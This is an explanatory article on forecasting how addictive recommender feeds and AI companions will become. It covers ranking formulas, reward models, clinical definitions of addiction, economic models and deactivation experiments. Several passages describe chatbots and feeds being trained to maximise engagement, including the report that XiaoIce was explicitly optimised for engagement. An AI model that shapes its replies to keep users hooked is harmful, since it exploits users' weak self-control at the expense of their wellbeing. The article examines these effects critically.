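# Forecasting how addictive recommender systems and AI companions will become

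## What are recommender systems and AI companions, and what would make them addictive?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce the feeds on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, as well as autoplay queues and suggestions of accounts to follow. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. The companies that run these products record what users do and can use those records to adjust the products so that people use them more. How addictive the products will become depends partly on how far companies can take those adjustments. It also depends on what "addictive" means, since heavy use alone is not addiction in the medical sense.

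### How a recommender system ranks a feed

A large platform may hold billions of items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of choosing among them into four stages. The platform first removes items that violate its rules. It then runs a fast, crude search for candidates the user might care about, typically a few hundred. Next, it ranks the candidates by giving each one a score. Finally, it reorders the list for secondary reasons, such as keeping one creator from filling the whole screen.

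The score is based on a machine-learning model's estimates of how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or share each candidate, and how long they will watch it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as asking how similar users behaved towards similar posts. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Predictions for any single post are still poor. He put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, across millions of users and posts.

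Engagement is the industry's word for all such measured use: clicks, watch time, messages sent, days returned. To turn several predictions into one score, the system multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Here P is the predicted probability that the user takes an action, and w is a number that sets how much the action counts. X (2026) describes its "For You" feed this way, with fifteen predicted actions. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The formula can also use an expected quantity in place of a probability. For example, a leaked TikTok document, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced in part, adds expected play time to the predictions for likes and comments. The document describes its equation as highly simplified.

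Suppose a video feed uses only two terms:

score = P(like) + 0.1 × expected seconds watched

The model gives video A a 10% chance of a like and expects the user to watch for 12 seconds. Each second counts for 0.1, so video A's score is 0.10 + 1.2 = 1.3. Video B has only a 2% chance of a like, but the model expects 30 seconds of watching, so its score is 0.02 + 3.0 = 3.02. Video B ranks first, although the user is five times less likely to like it. If each second counted for less than about 0.0044, video A would rank first with the same predictions.

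What a recommender system promotes therefore depends heavily on which actions the platform counts and how much weight it gives them. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that it appeared to leave out dwelling, which means pausing over a post while scrolling. He approved, because people pause over trashy material that they would never share. By May 2026, X included dwelling in its list of predicted actions, although its description does not give the weight. Some platforms replace the hand-weighted sum with a neural network that outputs the score directly. Moehring and colleagues explain that this network learns from past behaviour to which the platform has already assigned values, so the platform still chooses what to count.

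Platforms test such choices with A/B tests, experiments that give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do. The tests behind a decision to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with participants from seven major platforms. Teams also track retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, which can move in the opposite direction from clicks. When YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone in 2012 and added watch time, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

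Engagement optimisation means adjusting a system to increase measured use, and there is good evidence that it does so. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary feed also ranks posts by many other factors.

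### What an AI companion is

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended. Dedicated apps such as Replika, Character.ai and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce offer characters for the user to befriend or date, and each has millions of active users. The definition also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for questions and work but also for emotional support, sometimes in the same conversation.

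This makes it hard to count the people who use AI companions. Counting only users of companion apps leaves out people who confide in a general chatbot, but including all chatbot users adds people who only want help with practical tasks, such as making a spreadsheet.

Nearly all of these products use a language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model can produce many different replies to the same message, and developers can use feedback from users to shift which ones it tends to give. Users may press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two replies. Developers can also treat behaviour as feedback, such as whether the user wrote back or returned the next day.

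They then train a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how it predicts users will react. When the feedback consists of choices between two replies, a common method ties the scores to the choices like this:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

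In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because otherwise the trained model may drift into odd text that happens to score well. As a shortcut, developers can leave the language model unchanged, generate several replies to each message, score them all and send the best. This ranks replies much as a feed ranks items, except that the candidates are generated after the user writes.

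A reward model's scores depend on the feedback used to train it. If developers train it on ratings of helpfulness, it gives higher scores to replies that people rate as helpful. If they train it on whether the user sent another message, it gives higher scores to replies that keep the conversation going, which may or may not be the same replies. The makers of the companion XiaoIce had this second kind of aim and explicitly optimised for engagement metrics, according to Knox and colleagues.

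### What counts as addiction

*We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari's essay on the allure of AI companions, argues that worries about AI focus too much on subversion and too little on seduction. But "seduction" is a vague word, and so is "addictive" when it appears in an app review.

The closest official model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in the ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. For a diagnosis, the pattern must significantly impair the person's functioning, for instance in the family, at school or at work, and normally have lasted at least 12 months. The definition doesn't specify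 a number of hours. According to available studies, WHO says, only a small proportion of players have the disorder.

Researchers who want to describe addiction-like behavior without diagnosing it use the term "problematic use", meaning use that a person fails to control and that harms their sleep, work, health or relationships. Someone who watches videos for three hours every evening but stops easily when a friend calls is a heavy user, while someone who watches for only ninety minutes may have a problem if they have repeatedly tried to stop and are failing at school because of it.

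Questionnaires do not always distinguish between these two people. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave two widely used scales to 2,761 adolescents in Valencia and Madrid. Adolescents reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness if they scored high on items about failed attempts to cut down, distress when social media is out of reach, use as an escape from problems, and conflict with family or schoolwork. High scores on items about thinking a lot about social media and wanting more and more of it went with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with greater satisfaction with life. A scale that adds all the items together will therefore label some keen, healthy users as addicts. The study cannot show what causes what, because all the answers come from a single survey.

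Some psychiatrists are more willing to treat the condition as a disorder. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, tested the gaming criteria of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, on problematic social media use. Every criterion except deception had a diagnostic accuracy above 80%. People with problematic social media use did not differ significantly from people with gaming disorder in core symptoms, social impairment or severity. The two papers disagree about preoccupation and tolerance, which are among the DSM-5 criteria but which Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want to discount. They could both be right that a minority of users is seriously unwell. It is harder to determine how many healthy people a given test would misclassify as ill.

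Much everyday use is better described as habit than as addiction. A cue, such as a spare minute in a queue, prompts someone to open the app with hardly any thought. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 US adults and concluded that habit drives most excessive use of Instagram, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. NDTV's *New study shows most Instagram use is habit not addiction* reports that 18% of participants felt somewhat addicted and another 5% substantially so, but only 2% showed symptoms that pointed to a risk of addiction. In a follow-up with 824 Instagram users, those asked to think of their scrolling as an addiction reported less control over it and blamed themselves more, which is some reason to use the word "addiction" sparingly.

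Users of AI companions can also form an attachment, an emotional bond with the chatbot. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the idea of "abandoning" their companion by deleting the account. Such a bond can make a product hard to leave. But attachment is not in itself addiction by the ICD-11 pattern, because a person can be deeply attached to a chatbot, as to a dog or a sister, and still sleep, work and see friends.

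Addiction research also distinguishes wanting, the urge to do something, from liking, the enjoyment of doing it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory they first published in 1993. In their account, a dopamine system in the brain makes people want drugs and other rewards, but does not produce the pleasure of consuming them. Drugs can make that system lastingly oversensitive in vulnerable people, so that they want the drugs more without liking them more.

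The distinction matters for the ranking formula because most of what a platform records is closer to wanting than to liking. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a paper on YouTube Shorts, Google researchers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) concede that a long watch may reflect genuine enjoyment or passive consumption. A system that maximises watch time could raise the urge to keep watching without adding pleasure, but this is only a possibility. Robinson and Berridge built their theory on drugs, and whether a feed or a chatbot can sensitise the brain in the same way is a separate empirical question. People also finish dull videos for reasons unrelated to dopamine.

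Neither "social media addiction" nor "chatbot addiction" is a settled diagnosis. *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* (2026) notes that neither the ICD-11 nor the current DSM recognises problematic social media use as a disorder, though some researchers would place it in an ICD-11 category for other addictive behaviours. Neither manual has a separate entry for chatbot addiction, and researchers disagree about whether the heaviest chatbot users are addicted.

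Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 that he does not think people can be clinically addicted to social media, according to PBS News' *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted* (2026). On March 25 the jury awarded the plaintiff $6 million. It decided that Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, had designed the two products negligently and had also been negligent in not warning people about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Negligence is a legal finding about the companies' conduct, so the verdict leaves open whether people can be clinically addicted to social media.

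### Three quantities to forecast

A forecast that these systems will become "more addictive" could be about the number of people who use them, the time each user spends, or the share of users whose use is problematic. These can move in different directions. For example, a companion app might have 100 million users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it, with 2% of them, or 2 million people, using it problematically. Some years later it has 300 million users, but the new ones are casual, so the average has dropped to 20 minutes and the problematic share to 1%. The app has become less addictive by the last two measures, but total use has doubled from 50 million to 100 million hours a day, and the number of people with problematic use has risen to 3 million.

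The third quantity is by far the hardest to measure because it depends on the test and the group. Anderson and Wood found 2% of their American adults at risk of addiction to Instagram. The 2026 study of adolescents cites international surveys in which about one in ten met the criteria for problematic social media use. The age groups, apps and questionnaires all differ, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence of any trend, and a forecast of the share is meaningless unless the forecaster specifies the test. Platforms have a similar problem, because a two-week A/B test can detect a small change in watch time but is far too short to detect a pattern that doctors would normally want to see for a year.

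## Does the time people spend on a feed show what they want?

When an A/B test shows that a new ranking formula keeps people watching for longer, the company can interpret this as good for its users as well as for itself. People choose to open TikTok, so if they stay longer and come back the next day, they presumably like what they found there. Economists treat what people choose, given the alternatives, as evidence of what they want, and call this kind of inference revealed preference.

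People also ask for a lot of money to give these products up. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports a survey in which the median Facebook user asked for $99 a month to stop using the platform, and the median Instagram user asked for $100. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to their users in the United States, who pay nothing for them.

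But Sunstein also asked people how much they would pay to use Facebook, and the median user said $5. People often want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here they wanted about twenty times as much. Sunstein suspects that some of the low answers were protests against charging for something that had always been free. He also suggests that many users regard the time as wasted but spend it anyway, out of habit or some kind of addiction. He thinks neither price reliably measures whether Facebook makes people better off.

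### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest has eaten nearly all the chips, the host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. The host can't tell from how much the guest ate whether the guest wants more.

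Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The deliberating self looks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and can end the session whenever the impulsive self loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberating self's preferences as the user's real ones.

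A simplified version needs only one probability. Suppose that after each item the user continues with probability p and otherwise leaves. The user always sees the first item, sees the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the expected length of a session is

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items.

Suppose also that each item gives the user 0.8 units of value but takes time they could have spent on something worth 1 unit. Each item then leaves the user 0.2 units worse off. When p is 0.90, the expected session is 10 items and the user loses 2 units. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.95, the expected session doubles to 20 items, which an A/B test would record as a 100% gain in engagement, and the user's loss doubles to 4 units.

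A sensible person would never open such an app, since every item on it is a bad bargain. The full model gets round this by giving the user a reason to visit. At first the deliberating self gets an average value v from each item, and after each one it stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each still costs W, the value of the time. The impulsive self may keep the session going regardless, with probability p after each item. The expected results are:

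session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The overrun averages p/(1 − p) items rather than 1/(1 − p) because it can be zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberating self keeps the user away, so the session length is zero.

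Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | none: the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

If a platform raised p step by step, this user's sessions would nearly triple in length, and then the user would stop visiting. At p = 0.95, a visit would have run to 24 items and left the user a net 9 units worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues link this pattern to people who quit "cold turkey", often after being among the heaviest users. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest when the user's net benefit is zero.

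Engagement is a good guide in other cases. If p is zero and the platform finds better videos, sessions lengthen because users get more out of them. In practice, a change may well raise both value and moreishness. If v rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as p goes from 0 towards 1 in the example above, the user's net benefit climbs from 10 to about 11.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.94. Sessions get longer throughout, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone when it has passed the point where net benefit peaks.

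Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best content available, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does users very little harm.

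The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it can observe how long they stay, but not what they get out of it. A company that sells advertising has a further reason to lengthen sessions, but the problem would exist even without advertising. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users about how long they had wanted to stay, and check whether longer sessions go with more or less satisfaction.

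This model is theoretical, so it shows that longer sessions can hide a loss but not how often they do. It protects users by assuming they can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects a benefit of 6 from each visit but gets a loss of 9, and may keep coming back. The model also leaves out habit, so yesterday's session has no effect on today's urge to scroll.

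### How much use do people fail to control?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 to measure habit, where using a product now increases use later, and failures of self-control, where people use more than they had planned. They call the combination "addiction", as economists do. This standard is much looser than the ICD-11 pattern because it does not require serious harm.

About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements, installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

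One experiment measured habit by paying a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. Most people will scroll less while they are paid to, so what they did after the payments stopped is better evidence of habit. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

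To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits for each app. Each limit took effect the next day, and the phone blocked the app once the user reached the limit. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were already scrolling only as much as they wanted.

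The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on both the model and the measurements. Taken at face value, it means that about two-thirds of the time reflects what people would choose. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

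The researchers estimate that this overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. That is well below most estimates of what the platforms are worth to the same people, so a person can use an app too much and still be better off than without it.

The 31% could be too high or too low. The researchers walked participants through setting their limits, and a limit that people had to find in their phone's settings would probably have less effect. The participants were volunteers, although reweighting them to resemble the US population raised the estimate. The experiment also took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.

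The same three economists add in the original journal article, *Digital Addiction* (2022), that people give little thought to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Misjudgements like these would keep a user in the two-selves model returning even when it leaves them worse off.

People can overestimate how addicted they are and still underestimate how long they will scroll tonight. In Anderson and Wood's survey of Instagram users, far more people felt addicted than had symptoms that pointed to a risk of addiction. This counts against surveys that simply ask people whether they are addicted. In the baseline survey for the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of severe addiction, but it would be a mistake to treat all of them as patients. The measured minutes and the payments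 for the limit feature are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's idea of what addiction is.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

A person may be glad to be on a platform and still not want much of what its ranking system selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

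Participants rated the algorithm's selection of tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one. Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a shift of 0.06 would move a score from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But participants rated the algorithm's selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological one, and the political tweets it selected were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

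Twitter's own A/B tests had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Together with those tests, the audit suggests that ranking increased the time people spent but barely increased how much they said they valued the tweets. Both feeds came from the same person's account, so the difference isn't simply due to whom people had chosen to follow.

The audit covered a single point in time, so it could not show how months of using the ranked feed affect people. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling.

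Stated preferences also have problems. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each participant's feed from the tweets they had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that gave people what they asked for might well make their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided.

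### Using a platform and wishing it away

People can also spend time on a platform they dislike, without any failure of self-control, because everyone they know is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because they knew the researchers might later draw a price at random and make a real offer to a student who had asked for that much or less.

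Users wanted to be paid an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students kept using the platforms. About 90% of them put a positive value on staying. But when asked about having every participant at the university deactivate together, TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 to make it happen, and Instagram users $6. Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay even more.

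In what Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap, each student gains by joining, given that the others have joined, but many would be better off if none had. The most common reason such users gave for staying was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Fewer named addiction.

The averages slightly overstate how common the trap is. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence, so most would not have paid to remove it. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users gave answers implying they would be better off without TikTok on campus, but only 33% said in a plain survey that they would prefer a world without it. Students are also an unusual group, because so much of their social life happens among people on the same few apps.

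Such traps exist outside social media as well. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without any of them. That preference doesn't show that these buyers are addicted to luxury goods. A trap of this kind raises the number of people who use a product and may raise the time they spend on it, but neither increase means that any of them have lost control.

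Regret also varies between platforms, and the platform people spend more time on is not always the one they regret more. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports a Harris Poll of Americans aged 18 to 27 in which 47% wished that TikTok had never existed, compared with 15% for YouTube. Yet the average American teenager spends about two hours a day on YouTube and an hour and a half on TikTok. The comparison is rough because the poll and the usage figures cover different age groups.

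### Do people feel better when they stop?

If people get little from much of their scrolling, giving it up should do them some good. Allcott and others tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts, in an experiment published in 2020 that Sunstein discusses. It began with 2,743 users. Those who left for four weeks reported being happier, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed, though the overall gain was small, at 0.09 standard deviations.

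The researchers then asked how much money people would need to stay off Facebook for another month. The median answer was about $86, down from $100 before their month away. It is odd to ask for that much to repeat a pleasant month. Perhaps people stuck close to their first answer, or the improvement was too slight for them to notice. They may also want things from Facebook that have little to do with their mood. Those who left knew less about politics at the end, and some may have missed friends and relatives. A person can reasonably accept a bit more anxiety in exchange for family news, so even a clear improvement in mood would not prove that the time on Facebook was unwanted.

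*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest deactivation experiment to date, covering 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers offered $150 to a random 27% of users for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week. Offering both groups money to deactivate made both feel they were in a deactivation study, which reduced the risk that one group would report feeling better merely because the researchers seemed to expect it.

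On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the control group. For Instagram the difference was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, psychological interventions in one review improved emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

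These effects are small, but the experiment measured something closer to replacing one app with others than to going offline. People who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps on their phones, and people who left Facebook moved most of it. The experiment also included only people who would deactivate for $25 a week, which excludes the users who value the platform most and probably some who find it hardest to leave.

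Haidt and Rausch argue for larger effects. They cite a meta-analysis that pooled 32 trials in which people cut down on or quit social media. On average, depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.28 and wellbeing by 0.22. The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he mixed very short trials with longer ones. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, and longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156. They compare the bad first days to withdrawal, but people might also be irritable because they have lost touch with their group chats.

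The 32 trials had 5,544 participants in total, or about 170 each, while the 2025 experiment had more than 35,000. Its size and careful control group are reasons to trust its smaller estimates, at least for adults. We can learn little from it about 14-year-olds, because nobody under 18 took part.

A small average effect can matter a great deal for public health. Haidt and Rausch apply the 0.22 to a whole population, using a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. Moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations would cut the number of people below that line by about a third. With the Facebook result of 0.060, the same calculation gives a cut of about 11%. Both calculations assume that everyone shifts equally, which none of the trials establishes.

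Sceptics also point to the weak correlations between social media use and mental health among adolescents. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, gives them some support. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction as moving from heavy to light social media use. In the full sample of 47 countries, the gain was six times as large. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) notes that differences in social media use seem to explain little of the gap in wellbeing between the United States and the UK, and that most of the evidence in the report is correlational.

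Haidt and Rausch reply that averaging boys with girls, or social media with other screen use, hides a much stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. They cite studies that followed adolescents over time and found that heavier use predicted later symptoms, though some also found that symptoms predicted later use. These correlations are weak evidence for either side. Applying the usual correlational methods to data from the 2025 deactivation experiment gave results that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

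Part of the dispute comes from people choosing to read different sources. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, thinks that both sides expect too much from the deactivation trials. The public debate is mainly about what happens when a whole generation of teenagers joins social media and stays for years, but the trials mostly test what happens when one person, often an adult, quits for a few weeks while everyone else carries on. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks. If she quits alone, she may also feel left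 out, which would not happen if her whole class quit with her. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment seem to have understood this. Felton concludes that small effects in these trials are little evidence against large effects on a generation, though they are not evidence for large effects either, and he does not claim that they are.

He would like more trials that randomise whole groups of people. The nearest substitute is the natural experiment, in which researchers use an accident of timing in place of random assignment. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health got worse after high-speed internet arrived, especially among young women and girls. Another study found more symptoms of mental illness at American colleges after Facebook reached them between 2004 and 2006. Such studies capture effects on whole communities,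 but high-speed internet brought more than social media. Facebook also had no news feed in the period studied, so the college result cannot be due to engagement-based ranking.

Most of the research also comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) reports pilot experiments with 894 people in three countries. The researchers plan a larger experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, according to AXA Research Fund's *Testing the causal impact of social media around the globe*.

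## How could recommendation feeds hold attention for longer than they do now?

The largest experiments on quitting and self-control tested feeds from 2020 or earlier. Platforms have since rebuilt much of the software behind those feeds. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. She said video time on Facebook had grown by 9%.

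Both figures are totals, so they combine growth in users with growth in time per user. The explanation is also Meta's own. Live A/B tests are better evidence of what a change to the ranking system does, and several companies have published some.

### Better prediction

Older ranking models score each pairing of a person and a post separately, using summaries that engineers designed, such as how many camping videos the person watched last week. A generative recommender instead takes the person's history as a sequence and predicts their next action, much as a language model predicts the next word.

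Meta researchers showed in 2024 that this could work at very large scale, with a design named hierarchical sequential transduction units, or HSTU. (A transducer converts one sequence into another.) *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) and *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) both describe the method, which runs roughly like this:

1. The system lists the person's history in order, alternating items with actions: tent review, watched to the end; football clip, skipped; tent advert, clicked.
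2. The model turns each entry into a list of numbers and compares it with the other entries to estimate which past events matter now.
3. To find candidates, the model predicts which item should come next.
4. To rank a candidate, the model predicts which action would follow it, such as a skip or a share.

During training, the software compares these predictions with what people did and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The order of events can be very informative. Someone who watched five tent reviews and then bought a tent probably doesn't want a sixth review, but a model that only counted camping videos would predict that they do.

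Long histories take a lot of computation to process. Each video is paired with an action, so a history of 1,000 videos becomes a sequence of 2,000 entries, and comparing every entry with every other takes about 4 million comparisons. Doubling the history raises that to 16 million. Meta's *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a redesign that makes the model more than 21 times as efficient to run and 5 times as efficient to train. Faster software and longer histories also led to what Li called Meta's largest ranking improvement from a single release on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. It increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

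Whether prediction will keep improving with more computing power is less clear. In language models, error tends to follow a power law:

error = k × C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computing and k and a are constants. If a were 0.05, ten times the computing would cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Progress would continue, but each further step would cost ten times as much as the one before.

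Some evidence suggests that recommenders behave this way too. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, HSTU grew to 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while older designs stopped improving at around 200 billion. Li said in July 2026 that Meta had seen "healthy scaling laws" while training a new large model on recommendation data. But *UNGER* (2025) found that on a small public dataset of Amazon beauty products, HSTU stopped improving at eight layers and then got worse. A rival design, which also used information about what the products were, kept improving. A bigger model may need richer data as well as more computing power.

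These results concern the accuracy of predictions, and more accurate predictions may not increase time spent. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has tested both with OneRec, a system that replaces the separate stages of searching and ranking with one generative model. *OneRec* (2025) reports that in a live test, a version with 0.1 billion parameters raised total watch time by 0.57% over the existing system, and a version ten times as large raised it by 1.21%. An extra stage of training on preferences brought the gain to 1.68%. Two model sizes are too few to show how far the gains from larger models would continue.

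Later that year, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) described a test on Kuaishou's two main feeds, which had 400 million daily users. On its own, the generative model only matched the old system. Time in the app rose clearly only after Kuaishou added a reward model, which predicted how users would react to the generated recommendations and was used to choose among them.

Kuaishou has since tried other refinements. Generative recommenders of this kind identify each video by generating a short series of codes, and one bad code early on can ruin the recommendation. *PROMISE* (2026) uses another model to score each series before it is finished, using more computing at the moment of recommendation to find better ones. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos, and Kuaishou tested this design on its Brazilian app.

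| Live test | Compared with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | the older multi-stage system | +1.68% total watch time |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | the older multi-stage system | +0.54% time in the app on Kuaishou, +1.24% on Kuaishou Lite |
| *PROMISE* | a generative recommender with ordinary search | +0.12% time in the app per user on Kuaishou, +0.16% on Kuaishou Lite |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | a simpler OneRec | +0.37% time per device |

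For someone who spends an hour a day on the app, a gain of 1.24% is 45 seconds. No user would notice that, but gains can accumulate. If a company launched twenty changes a year that each added 0.5%, and all the gains lasted, time per user would rise by about 10% a year. That assumption is generous because companies tend to launch the changes that scored best in noisy tests, which inflates the measured gains. The last three tests in the table also ran for only a week, too short to show whether people tire of the new recommendations.

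Extra watching doesn't always mean extra time in the app. In the *PROMISE* test on Kuaishou, total watch time rose by 0.43%, but time in the app rose by only 0.12%. Much of the additional watching probably replaced other things people did in the app, such as reading comments.

A model that learns from past behaviour can also recommend too few new videos, because nobody has watched them yet. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that people spent more time in the app when Kuaishou tested the next version of its system, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. If creators stop posting because fewer people see their work, the gain in time spent could shrink. Language models may help because they can classify a video before anyone has watched it. Meta now runs every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram through a language model to record features such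 as topic and tone. Li said that more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's Feed were less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier.

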